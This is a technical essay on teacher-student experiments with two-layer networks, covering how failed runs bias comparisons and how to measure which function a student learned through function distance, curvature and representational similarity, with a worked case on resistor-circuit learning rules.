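Some runs stop improving before they fit. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, so gradient descent stays there even if much better solutions exist elsewhere. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that local minima with positive loss can exist even for realisable targets with Gaussian inputs, where several theorists had hoped to show there were none. The teacher and student each add up $k$ ReLU units, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Such minima exist for every $k$ from 6 to 20, and also for nearly all teachers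 with Gaussian weight vectors once the input dimension is high enough. The loss is an average over all Gaussian inputs, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause.

Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts at each network size. The student became trapped in a local minimum in 0.3 per cent of runs with 6 units, 35 per cent with 10 and 94 per cent with 20. In the trapped six-unit students, five units closely resembled five of the teacher's units, while the sixth pointed away from the teacher's remaining unit. The average squared error of the trapped students was about 2.4 per cent of the teacher's variance with 6 units and 1 per cent with 20. A typical trapped student would therefore count as a fit if the threshold were 5 per cent of the variance.

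Choosing the threshold from a histogram of final losses is safer, because finished and stuck runs usually form separate groups. Safran and Shamir found no final losses between 0.001 and 0.01. Sandbrink and colleagues, who set their threshold at $10^{-18}$, also found a large gap between the losses of successful and unsuccessful students. A threshold this low requires 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes an output near 1 by up to about $10^{-7}$, so the loss can hardly fall below $10^{-15}$.

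A histogram is only informative if the runs have converged. A very small gradient is evidence that a run has converged, but not that the student fits. Sandbrink and colleagues trained each student for up to two hours by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), then for up to two more hours with an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss. The curvature at the end of a run helps to classify failures. The student is in a true local minimum if the loss curves upwards in every direction, but a longer run might still make progress if some directions are flat.

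### How often students fail

The success rate depends strongly on the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues gave their students the same width as the teacher and 10,000 Gaussian inputs, and drew the teachers from three distributions:

- *Maximally dissimilar* teachers have weight vectors that point in directions as different from one another as possible. Half of their output weights are 1 and half are −1, and their biases lie between −2/3 and 2/3.
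- *Standard* teachers have independent Gaussian weight vectors, no biases and output weights of random sign.
- *Minimally dissimilar* teachers have weight vectors that all lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction. Their output weights are all 1, and their biases are evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5.

The table gives the percentage of completed ReLU runs that ended with a loss below $10^{-18}$.

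| Inputs | Units | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 2 | 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 2 | 16 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 8 | 4 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 16 | 4 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

The three distributions rank in the same order in every row except the one for 16 units, where standard teachers appear easiest. But only 267 to 302 of the 1,500 runs per distribution finished at that size, and Sandbrink and colleagues excluded runs that produced no output file in time. The success rate with standard teachers would be 2 per cent if all the missing runs had failed and 83 per cent if they had all succeeded. The ranges for the other two distributions are about as wide, so the ranking at 16 units is unknown. A third of the runs with 16 inputs are also missing, so the apparent drop from 8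 inputs may not be real.

The number of teachers is also unclear. The paper describes 10 teachers per setting with 50 students each, which makes 500 runs, but its results table gives 1,500.

The ranking does not depend on the ReLU. With two inputs and four units, tanh students succeeded on 82 per cent of runs with maximally dissimilar teachers, 67 per cent with standard teachers and 38 per cent with minimally dissimilar teachers. For softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, the figures were 80, 30 and 10 per cent.

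### How students get stuck

Sandbrink and colleagues call a failure an out-of-bounds minimum if the boundary at which some ReLU unit switches on has moved outside the data, and an interior minimum if every boundary is still inside. For a unit with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$, the boundary's signed distance from the origin is $-b/\lVert w\rVert$. An out-of-bounds unit that is off for every example has no gradient, so it cannot recover. A unit that is on for every example can sometimes recover, but not if its output weight has the wrong sign for the remaining error. In an interior minimum, two student units may match the same teacher unit and leave another teacher unit unmatched.

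In a network with a single unit, training can move the unit's boundary outside the data. With unlimited Gaussian inputs and an output weight that always takes its best value, training reaches the teacher from every start. If the student's unit starts at a large angle to the teacher's, its boundary first moves far out and then returns. A finite sample has no examples that far out, so the boundary never returns. In simulations with ordinary training, success depended strongly on the starting angle, and no student succeeded if its output weight started with the wrong sign.

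In larger networks, teachers whose output weights all had the same sign mostly caused out-of-bounds failures, while teachers with mixed signs mostly caused interior failures. Giving minimally dissimilar teachers mixed signs raised the success rate only slightly. Teachers with well-spread directions but the same sign throughout did little better, so teachers are easy to fit only when both their directions and their signs vary.

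Many units left the data before their output weights had the right sign, so Sandbrink and colleagues trained the output weights faster and the hidden units' biases more slowly, for example by a factor of ten each. This kept more units within the data and raised the success rate for all three kinds of teacher, while the opposite change lowered it. Replacing gradient flow with Adam did not help.

Adjusting the learning rates in this way is an attractive fix, but it also changes the learner. A study comparing architectures should make the same adjustment for all of them, and its conclusions then apply to the adjusted training procedure.

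### What happens when failed runs are left out

A failed run does not end at an interpolating solution, so it cannot count as a choice among them. But leaving it out changes which starting points the remaining students represent. Sandbrink and colleagues measured each student's similarity to its teacher before training by pairing up their hidden units in the way that maximises

$$\sum_{k} v_{p(k)}\,v_k^*\;w_{p(k)}\cdot w_k^*,$$

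where $p(k)$ is the student unit paired with teacher unit $k$, the $v$'s are output weights and the asterisks mark the teacher's weights. Among students of the same teacher, this overlap predicted better than chance which ones would fit and which would end in out-of-bounds minima. It did not predict interior minima. The students that fit are therefore disproportionately those that began near the answer.

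The overlap also helps explain why dissimilar teachers are easier. In a simplified calculation with two inputs and two units, the expected overlap is proportional to $|\sin(\theta/2)|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the teacher's two weight vectors. It is zero when the vectors coincide and largest when they point in opposite directions. Random student units tend to point in different directions, so they are more likely to start close to a varied set of teacher units.

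Invented numbers can illustrate how much this selection could matter. Suppose that two learners each train 1,000 students on a small training set that several functions fit, with 500 starting near the teacher and 500 far from it. For both learners, among the students that fit the training set, 90 per cent of those that started near the teacher end close to its function, compared with 30 per cent of those that started far away. The learners differ only in how often their students fit the training set.

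| Learner | Near starts that fit | Far starts that fit | Fitted students close to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| B | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 570 of 950 (60%) |

The whole difference of 18 percentage points comes from the discarded runs, although it makes learner A seem to have a much stronger preference for the teacher's function. The experiments of Sandbrink and colleagues establish the selection but not this consequence, because they used so many examples that students that fit had essentially no choice of function left. The size of the effect on smaller training sets is an open question, so researchers have to check it in each study.

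One way to check is to give both learners the same starting weights and keep only the starts from which both fit. In the invented example, if the two learners' failures are otherwise unrelated, both then have a share of 78 per cent and the false difference disappears. The result applies only to those starts. Comparing near and far starts separately also works here, but it would not correct for interior minima, which the overlap does not predict. When many runs are missing, the experimenter can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the true share. Learner A's could be anywhere from 39 to 89 per cent, depending on where its 500 failed students would have ended if they had fitted. For learner B the range is only 57 to 62 per cent.

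Experimenters should fix the number of training runs per teacher in advance. If they keep training new students until 50 fit, the failures go unreported. For every teacher and learner, a study should report how many runs it started, how many finished, how many met the threshold and how the others ended. Dropping teachers that no student can fit biases the results towards teachers that are easy to fit.

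### Students that stop at a simpler function

Sometimes a student's failure to fit is the most interesting result. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, trained students with 10,000 ReLU units, five inputs and very small starting weights on a linear teacher with added noise of variance 0.09. The students had 60,000 weights, more than enough to fit a few thousand noisy targets. On small training sets they fitted the noise and generalised badly. Beyond about 3,000 examples they stopped fitting it and settled close to the linear function with the smallest squared error on the training data.

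The small starting weights explain this behaviour. The hidden units change direction long before they grow, turning towards a limited set of directions that depends on the data. This set can be large when there are few examples, but with many examples it shrinks to a few directions, so thousands of units gather into a handful of groups and the network behaves like a narrow one. Boursier and Flammarion proved that for a linear teacher, certain symmetric input distributions and a suitable small initialisation, students of any width end near the least-squares solution once the number of examples exceeds the order of $d^3\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. When they doubled the number of inputs to ten, students kept interpolating until there were around 10,000 examples and came close to least squares only at about 80,000.

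A rival explanation is that the steps of gradient descent are too large to settle at an interpolating solution. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion continued training a student on 8,000 examples for another four million steps while lowering the learning rate to about $10^{-8}$. The training loss fell only from about 0.082 to just over 0.0815, so large steps did not cause this student's failure to fit. Other studies can use the same test on students whose training loss seems to have stopped falling.

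A random teacher gave similar results. The target was the average of five ReLU units with Gaussian weights, again with noise. Students stopped interpolating at around 2,000 examples, but their training and test losses did not both come close to the noise variance until around 17,000.

A study of this kind that kept only students with a loss below $10^{-18}$ would discard every student on the larger training sets and miss the main finding. These students show a bias towards simple functions, although it is not a preference among interpolating solutions. Experimenters should therefore record which functions the students that fail to fit compute, as well as how many fail. Without noise, the linear experiment would not reveal the effect, because the least-squares solution would be the teacher itself and would fit exactly. Theory also predicts that very wide students with large starting weights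 do interpolate, so a comparison between large and small starting weights on a large noisy dataset may compare students that fit with students that do not.

A student narrower than its teacher generally cannot fit a large training set. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) studied such students with S-shaped units and teachers with perpendicular weight vectors. When the student had less than about 0.46 times as many units as the teacher, every run ended with all but one student unit copying a teacher unit and the last one averaging the remaining teacher units. Above a ratio of about 0.6, each student unit approximately copied a different teacher unit. For such students, equal fit has to mean that the runs have converged and that their losses are equally close to the lowest loss known for that width.

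### Whether to use a wider student

The usual way to avoid failed runs is to give the student more units than the teacher. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, one extra unit cut the share of trapped students from 35 to 0.1 per cent with 10-unit teachers and from 93 to 49 per cent with 19-unit teachers. They found no trapped students with two or more extra units, in networks of up to 20 units.

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) built harder teachers, with many parallel boundaries that divide the input space like a checkerboard. For a teacher with four inputs and four units, none of 20 students of the same width reached zero loss. Students four times as wide as their teachers reliably came close to zero loss in most settings but rarely reached it in a reasonable time. Training was slowest when the teacher had at least as many units as inputs. Widening the students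 can therefore replace a few large failures with many small remaining losses, which again have to be matched.

Martinelli and colleagues consider random teachers easy because their weight vectors tend to be perpendicular, but the vectors only tend to be perpendicular when there are many more inputs than units. In experiments by Sandbrink and colleagues with two inputs and four units, about half of the students of standard teachers failed. Perpendicular vectors do not guarantee success either. Safran and Shamir used teachers with perpendicular vectors and fixed all output weights at 1, and 94 per cent of their 20-unit students got trapped.

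Extra width does not remove every local minimum. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* that one particular ReLU teacher with two inputs and three units has local minima with positive loss at every student width from three upwards. A wider student can reproduce a three-unit student stuck at such a minimum by splitting one of its units into copies, and no small change to the wider student lowers the loss. Adding a trainable linear function of the inputs to the student removes these minima. The proof covers teachers with positive output weights whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, and student minima with no negative output weights. The theorems do not cover how often training ends in these minima, so they are compatible with the low failure rates of wide students in experiments.

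Widening the student also changes the distribution over functions it starts from, so any posterior sample used as a reference has to come from the wider network too. The wider student's weights are harder to interpret, because extra width allows duplicate and cancelling units. The data may also be consistent with more of the functions it can compute. For the tanh teacher with 10 inputs and 5 units, the formula $Md+K+1$ gives 56 examples for a student of equal width and 71 for one with 20 units. With 60 examples, almost every interpolating solution of the narrow student computes the teacher's function, while the wide student may still have interpolating solutions that compute other functions.

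Wide students are the right choice for studying overparameterised networks, and all the learners should have the same width. In a study of students with the teacher's width, wide students cannot replace those that failed to fit the teacher. The experimenter can instead use teachers that students of both widths often fit, and check whether the preference found in wide students also appears in narrow ones.

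## Measuring which solution the student reached

Students that fit the training data equally well can compute different functions, so researchers compare the networks' outputs on new inputs. They also examine the weights, but these are less direct evidence of which function a student learned, because students with different weights can compute the same function.

### Function distance

To estimate the function distance between two networks $f$ and $g$, an experimenter runs both on the same $N$ new inputs:

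$$D(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) found that a few hundred inputs were enough to estimate distances between image classifiers to within a few per cent. A sample that small works when two networks differ a little on most inputs, but not when they differ a lot on rare ones, as ReLU students can outside the training range. For example, with standard Gaussian inputs, the function distance between the earlier student $\max(x,0)+5\max(x-2,0)$ and its teacher $\max(x,0)$ is 0.144, or 42 per cent of the teacher's variance, and all of it comes from the 2.3 per cent of inputs above 2. An estimate from 300 inputs has a standard error of 80 per cent of the true value. Using 100,000 inputs reduces this to about 4 per cent, and a random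 teacher can label that many with very little compute.

Like errors, distances are easiest to compare as fractions of the teacher's variance. On this scale, a student that always outputs the teacher's mean is at distance 1 from the teacher, and two unrelated networks with the teacher's mean and variance are at distance 2 from each other. Some papers instead report the square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) distance, which makes small differences look larger. For example, an RMS distance of 0.16 is a function distance of 0.026.

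Two students can have the same error against the teacher and still compute different functions. If both have an RMS error of 0.3, they may compute the same function or differ by up to 0.6, depending on whether they err in the same direction. *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in forecasts of stock-price volatility. Two networks of the same architecture, one trained with stochastic gradient descent and the other with Adam, had RMS errors within 0.00002 of each other, but their forecasts were 0.0593 apart.

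### Numerical error and the spread between starts

Before attributing a distance to a difference between two learners, the experimenter needs to know how large a distance arises without one.

Numerical error sets a lower limit on the differences between solutions that can be meaningfully measured. One way to estimate this limit is to train the same learner twice from the same starting weights on the same data, changing only a numerical detail such as the solver's step size. The two solutions may differ by far more than rounding error. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on identical sequences of examples after slightly altering the weights of one copy. Early in training, altering a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, with a rise in loss along the straight line between them. The same alteration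 later in training had no such effect.

Leftover training loss also limits what the distance between two students can show. A student with training loss $L$ has an RMS error of $\sqrt{2L}$ on the training inputs. For $L=3\times10^{-6}$ this is 0.0024, so an RMS distance below 0.0024 may only reflect unfinished training.

The next baseline is the spread between students of one learner that start from different weights. Let $W_A$ be the average distance between two students of learner $A$, and $C_{AB}$ the average distance between a student of $A$ and a student of $B$. Cortesi and colleagues divided $C_{AB}$ by the average of $W_A$ and $W_B$, using RMS distances. When they compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimiser, on a feedforward network, the ratio was 2.08. The Muon students were unusually alike, which lowered the denominator, and dividing by the larger of $W_A$ and $W_B$ instead gave 1.35.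 For a transformer the two ratios were 1.13 and 1.08, and the 95 per cent interval for the second included 1.

With squared distances, subtraction is more informative than division. For independent runs,

$$C_{AB}-\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)=D(\bar f_A,\bar f_B),$$

where $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the learners' average functions. In the earlier two-weight model, let $A$ be gradient descent from standard Gaussian starting weights and $B$ the learner that always finds the smallest-absolute-sum solution. Then $W_A=2$, $W_B=0$ and $C_{AB}=1.2$, and the subtraction gives 0.2, which is the squared distance between the two average solutions. Dividing by the larger spread would give 0.6 and hide the difference. A result of zero shows only that the averages agree, not that the students scatter around them in the same way.

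Giving both learners the same starting weights reduces the influence of those weights on the comparison. Cortesi and colleagues fixed both the starting weights and the order of the data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimisers' final predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from repeated runs of one optimiser.

### Teachers as the unit of replication

The last baseline is the variation between teachers, which can be large because, as Sandbrink and colleagues found, some are much harder than others. Counting repeated measurements of the same unit as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) illustrates it with an experiment on whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each gives ten measurements,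 as does weighing the brains of five mice of each sex once, but only the second design addresses the question.

Suppose two learners each train 50 students on each of six teachers, with paired starting weights. The average errors below are invented and are given as percentages of the teacher's variance.

| Teacher | Learner A | Learner B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
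| 3 | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| 6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The experiment does not show which learner is better on teachers of this kind. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends first reducing each independent unit to one number. The six differences in the table then give a standard error of 1.18 and a 95 per cent interval from −1.5 to 4.5. If the paired differences on a single teacher have a standard deviation of 4 points, treating all 300 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.27 and an interval from 1.0 to 2.0, which makes Learner B seem clearly better.

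Ten times as many students on the same six teachers would lower the standard error only to about 1.16. Spreading the original 300 pairs over 30 teachers would lower it to about 0.57. In general, if a fraction $\rho$ of the variance lies between teachers, $S$ runs on each of $T$ teachers are worth

$$\frac{TS}{1+(S-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Here $\rho$ is about one third, and the 300 pairs are worth 17.

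The same calculation applies whenever runs share a component. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses 125 runs of the language model BERT, made by fine-tuning each of 25 pretrained copies five times. On two tasks, the pretrained copy accounted for 38% of the variance, so the 125 runs were about as informative as 50 independent ones. The paper notes that a comparison that reuses one pretrained copy "estimates a different and narrower quantity". Likewise, a study with one teacher can show that learners differ on that teacher, but not that they differ on teachers in general.

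Reusing the same few starting weights for every teacher creates a similar problem. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates the effects of training seeds, test environments and their combination. With teachers in place of environments, the variance of an average over $T$ teachers and the same $S$ starts is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{TS}^2}{TS},$$

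where the last term also includes any remaining noise. Adding teachers does not reduce the middle term. It is therefore better to draw new starting weights for each teacher and share them only between the learners.

A teacher study should use function distance as its main measure and report the share of students that recover the teacher alongside it, because a graded measure can need fewer seeds than a yes-or-no one. When Reveron-Fonseca compared agents with and without memory on a navigation task, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred, because evaluation noise made up 76 per cent of the variation in that verdict.

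The number of teachers needed can also change during training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses teachers that approximate a known target imperfectly. The curves for different teachers were indistinguishable while the students learned the target, then separated once the students began to copy each teacher's random errors.

### A worked case: learning rules in resistor circuits

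Dangol measured numerical error, the effect of the learning rule and the spread between starting points in the same kind of simulated circuit. Each circuit had 10 to 12 nodes joined by 19 to 27 adjustable resistors, whose conductances acted as the weights. The inputs were voltages applied at some nodes, and the outputs were voltages read at others. The teacher was a reference circuit with the same layout that supplied the targets, so the targets were realisable.

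Dangol compared three learning rules that adjust resistors by comparing two equilibrium states of the circuit. Equilibrium propagation pushes the outputs with a small force proportional to their error. Coupled learning holds the outputs a small step closer to their targets. Adjoint coupled learning begins with the outputs held exactly at their targets and uses the force needed to keep them there. Dangol used two outputs for this comparison. In a circuit with one output, the first two rules follow the same path at different speeds, so no experiment could find a difference between the functions they learn.

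For these linear circuits, the distance between two input-output maps is the size of their difference divided by the size of one of them. For isotropic inputs, this is a relative RMS distance.

| What changed | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Solver's step size only | $3.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Equilibrium propagation to coupled learning | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ |
| Equilibrium propagation to adjoint coupled learning | $1.2\times10^{-3}$ |
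| Direction of the starting weights (distance from the average map) | 0.16 |

Switching from equilibrium propagation to coupled learning typically moved the function about 6,000 times as far as numerical error did, so the effect is real. It is also tiny, since the spread between starts was about 9,000 times larger than the effect of switching rules. The first comparison alone would make the rule look important, while the second alone might hide its effect. In at least one run, the functions learned under the two rules differed by only $1.4\times10^{-9}$, which is within numerical error. The exact ratios may not hold for other circuits, because the rule comparisons came from three circuit layouts with 12 starts each and the spread between starts came from a single layout.

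The rules' effect on generalisation was smaller still. After training on one input-output pair, the three rules had median errors on the full map of 0.0879, 0.0879 and 0.0881. All three recovered the map when trained on three pairs, which determine it completely.

Dangol also varied the scale of the starting conductances while keeping their ratios fixed. If every resistor is trainable, the scale cannot matter, because a linear circuit's output voltages depend only on ratios of conductances. In a voltage divider with conductances $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, for example, the output is a fraction $\kappa_1/(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)$ of the input, so doubling both conductances leaves it unchanged. Adding a fixed resistor of conductance 1 between the output and ground changes the fraction to $\kappa_1/(\kappa_1+\kappa_2+1)$, and doubling both trainable conductances from 1 to 2 then raises it from 1/3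 to 2/5.

Experiments on 20 random layouts with 16 resistors each confirmed that fixed parts make the learned function depend on the starting scale. Changing the scale by a factor of two or four changed the learned function by a median of 12 per cent when four elements were fixed rectifiers, which conduct mainly in one direction, and by 8 per cent when they were fixed ordinary resistors. With every element trainable, the median change was $3\times10^{-8}$. A single fixed rectifier had about as much effect as eight. Adjoint coupled learning depended on the starting scale as strongly as equilibrium propagation did, so the effect came from the circuit rather than the learning rule.

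In a further experiment, on circuits with rectifiers, the significance of the result depended on whether runs or layouts were counted. At a matched training loss of $3\times10^{-6}$, adjoint coupled learning had a higher test error than equilibrium propagation in 29 of 36 paired runs ($p=0.0003$ in a sign test). These runs came from six layouts. Adjoint coupled learning was worse on four, better on one and neither better nor worse on the last, and a sign test on four against one gives $p=0.375$. Dangol notes that the result varied between layouts and did not reappear in 50-node circuits, where adjoint coupled learning was worse in 6 of 15 runs. If training had stopped after a fixed time, adjoint coupled learning would have appeared to generalise better, because it trains fastest.

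### Why weight distance misleads

The ordinary distance between two networks' weights, listed in order, can be large when the networks compute the same function and small when their functions are very different. Swapping the two units of the earlier network $3\max(x_1+2x_2,0)-\max(x_2-x_1,0)$ leaves the function unchanged but moves the weights by 6.5, which is more than the length of the whole weight vector, 4.1. Conversely, a ReLU unit with incoming weight 100 and output weight 0.01 computes $\max(x,0)$, and adding 0.1 to the output weight multiplies the function by 11.

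In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, Benjamin and colleagues found that the ratio of function distance to weight distance fell during training and settled at about the time the test error stopped improving. For most of training, the two distances from one pass through the data to the next were negatively correlated. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports an example from number theory in which fifty models agreed on 99.2 per cent of test predictions on average, although the loss rose sharply along straight lines between their weights.

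Kwok and colleagues also compared networks after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, which removes the effect of swaps. In ReLU networks, the experimenter can also rescale each unit so that its incoming weight vector has length one. Neither step deals with duplicated or cancelling units in a wide student.

### Overlaps between units

The researcher can also compare each student unit with the teacher's units. The overlap $R_{in}$, the dot product of the weight vectors of student unit $i$ and teacher unit $n$, helps show which teacher unit a student unit resembles. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. The researcher must also record the output weights, because a student unit that matches a teacher unit perfectly still contributes nothing to the output if its output weight is zero.

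Goldt and colleagues trained students with S-shaped activation functions on noisy targets. Extra width hurt when they trained only the first layer and helped when they trained both, and they used overlaps to explain why. When they trained both layers of a five-unit student on a two-unit teacher, two student units matched the first teacher unit and three matched the second. The output weights in each group added up to about the output weight of the matching teacher unit.

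For a teacher with one unit and an output weight of 1, their formulas show the size of both effects. At a small learning rate $\eta$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the final error of a student with $K$ units, in multiples of $\sigma^2\eta/2\pi$, is approximately

$$K-1+\frac1{\sqrt3}\ \text{(first layer trained)},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt3\,K}\ \text{(both layers trained)}.$$

With one unit both formulas give 0.58. With four units they give 3.58 and 0.14, a 25-fold difference.

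The units of ReLU students did not match up with teacher units in this way. The students' error grew with width when only the first layer was trained and stayed constant when both layers were. But on small enough training sets, the best students with only the first layer trained were wider than the teacher.

Linear students with every output weight fixed at $1/K$ had lower errors than linear students trained in both layers. Training both layers would also have left the weights they reached unchanged, but stochastic gradient descent from small random weights never reached them. Students trained in both layers could have represented this better solution, so the architecture alone cannot explain why they missed it.

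### Norm, curvature and rank

The squared norm of a student's weights is easy to compute, but in a ReLU network it changes when a unit is rescaled. Doubling the incoming weights of the first unit in the two-unit example and halving its output weight raises the squared norm from 17 to 25.25. The sum

$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert$$

stays at 8.12, which makes it a better basis for comparing ReLU students. For networks without biases it equals half the smallest squared norm that rescaling can achieve.

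Curvature explains more precisely how weight distance relates to function distance. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss, here averaged over new inputs. Couto and colleagues calculated it at the teacher's own weights, where the loss and its slope are zero. If a student's weights differ from the teacher's by a small vector $\delta$, then

$$D(f,f^*)\approx\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta.$$

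A displacement of length $\ell$ in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ therefore produces a function distance of $\lambda\ell^2$. For a displacement of 0.1, the function distance is 0.01 if $\lambda=1$, $10^{-6}$ if $\lambda=10^{-4}$, and zero to second order in $\ell$ if $\lambda=0$.

The rank of $H$ is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature. For linear and polynomial networks, Couto and colleagues interpret it as an effective number of parameters. A linear network with 10 inputs and 10 hidden units has 110 weights but a rank of 10, since it can compute only functions of the form $a\cdot x$. With the activation $z+\epsilon z^2$, the rank is 65, from 10 coefficients for the linear part and 55 for the quadratic part. Adding another 10 hidden units doubles the number of weights but leaves the rank at 65.

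With the activation $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, every direction had non-zero curvature in their numerical experiments, so all the weights counted. But many curvatures were close to zero, and they shrank as the networks grew, so the measured rank depends on the cutoff below which the experimenter treats a curvature as zero. Small curvatures also slow the end of training. Near the teacher's weights, the loss eventually falls as $e^{-2\lambda_{\min}t}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero curvature, so reducing the loss by a given factor takes a hundred times longer if $\lambda_{\min}$ is a hundred times smaller. Couto and colleagues confirmed this in a linear network by copying the teacher's weights to a student, adding noise and training it.

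These calculations use unlimited data. A student that exactly fits $n$ examples has a training-loss Hessian of rank at most $n$, so a student with 220 weights and 55 examples has at least 165 flat directions. Moving along some of these directions changes the function on new inputs. To find them, the experimenter can compute the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T}$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the student's output with respect to its weights, once on the training inputs and once on new ones. The training data don't determine the function along directions that are flat only on the training inputs.

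Curvature, like the norm, depends on how a network divides its weights between layers. The model $f(x)=vwx$, with inputs of unit variance, computes $f(x)=x$ both at $v=w=1$ and at $v=10$, $w=0.1$. The largest curvature of the loss is $v^2+w^2$, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. One optimiser may therefore find flatter solutions than another even when both learn the same function.

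### The same function with different internal representations

Researchers also compare networks by their hidden activations, the values of the hidden units for each input. They often take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives a representational similarity matrix. Two networks with similar matrices represent the same inputs as alike in the hidden layer, even if their units are in a different order.

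Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden-layer similarity matrices, and different functions with the same matrix. For example, one network can compute $x_1+x_2$ using hidden units $x_1$ and $x_2$ with output weights (1, 1), and another can compute it using hidden units $x_1+x_2$ and $0.1x_2$ with output weights (1, 0). Their function distance is zero, but for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first network's hidden activations are perpendicular, while the second network's have a cosine of 0.995. Changing the first network's output weights to (1, −1) changes its function to $x_1-x_2$ but leaves its similarity matrix the same.

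Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this leaves by constructing an optimal solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. If the solution must also minimise the summed squared norms of both layers' weights, the similarity matrix is unique. Minimising the squared norms of the hidden activations and the output weights also gives a unique matrix, though generally a different one. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, success depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and less on whether the networks computed the same function.

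Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units trained on the MNIST digits. Adding units with zero output weight, duplicating units or rescaling them changed the similarity matrix but left every output, and therefore the test error, unchanged. Adding random noise to the weights distinguished the altered networks from the originals because the altered networks' test error rose faster, although networks with duplicated units lost less accuracy because the duplicates averaged out some of the noise. In the linear case, they proved that the solutions least sensitive to suitably scaled weight noise are exactly those that minimise the norms of the activations and output weights. If students from many different starts converge on one similarity matrix, the learner may therefore favour solutions with low norm or low sensitivity to noise, even when all of its students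 compute the teacher's function.

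## Separating the architecture's preference from the optimiser's

Students trained from many different starts may all learn similar functions because the architecture has far more weight settings for those functions than for others, or because the optimiser favours them. Posterior samples can separate these causes. They are drawn without an optimiser, so any preference among them comes from the architecture and the prior over its weights. If gradient-trained students with the same architecture and data compute functions that differ from those of the posterior samples, the difference comes from the training procedure.

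### Guess-and-check

The simplest way to draw posterior samples is guess-and-check:

1. Choose the architecture, the prior, the training set and the tolerance that counts as a fit.
2. Draw every weight from the prior.
3. Run the network on the training inputs and discard it if it misses any target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a draw fits. That network is a posterior sample.
5. Start again for the next sample, and compare the whole collection with the trained students on new inputs.

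If a draw fits with probability $p$, guess-and-check takes $1/p$ draws on average. A network that assigned two classes by coin flips would fit $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so finding one that fits would take about 65,000 draws for 16 examples and 4.3 billion for 32. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, so they often fit simple labels in fewer draws than this, but the number of draws still tends to grow exponentially with the number of examples.

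In regression, a draw from a continuous prior never matches a target exactly, so the number of draws needed also depends on the tolerance. In the earlier two-weight model with standard Gaussian weights, guess-and-check needs about 42 draws to get within 0.1 of the target and 418 to get within 0.01. With $n$ examples that constrain the network independently, a tolerance ten times as strict multiplies the number of draws by about $10^n$. If a draw lands close enough to each target 5 per cent of the time, five examples take about 3 million draws and ten take about 10 trillion. Gradient descent can fit the targets far more closely than guess-and-check, so the comparison should use each student's weights from when it first met the tolerance.

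### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well fill most of the region of weight space that fits the training data. In terms of the prior,

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{error on new inputs}<\epsilon\mid\text{the network fits the training data}\bigr)\approx1$$

for some small $\epsilon$. If this holds, the optimiser needs no special preference for good solutions, because almost any way of reaching a fit leads to one.

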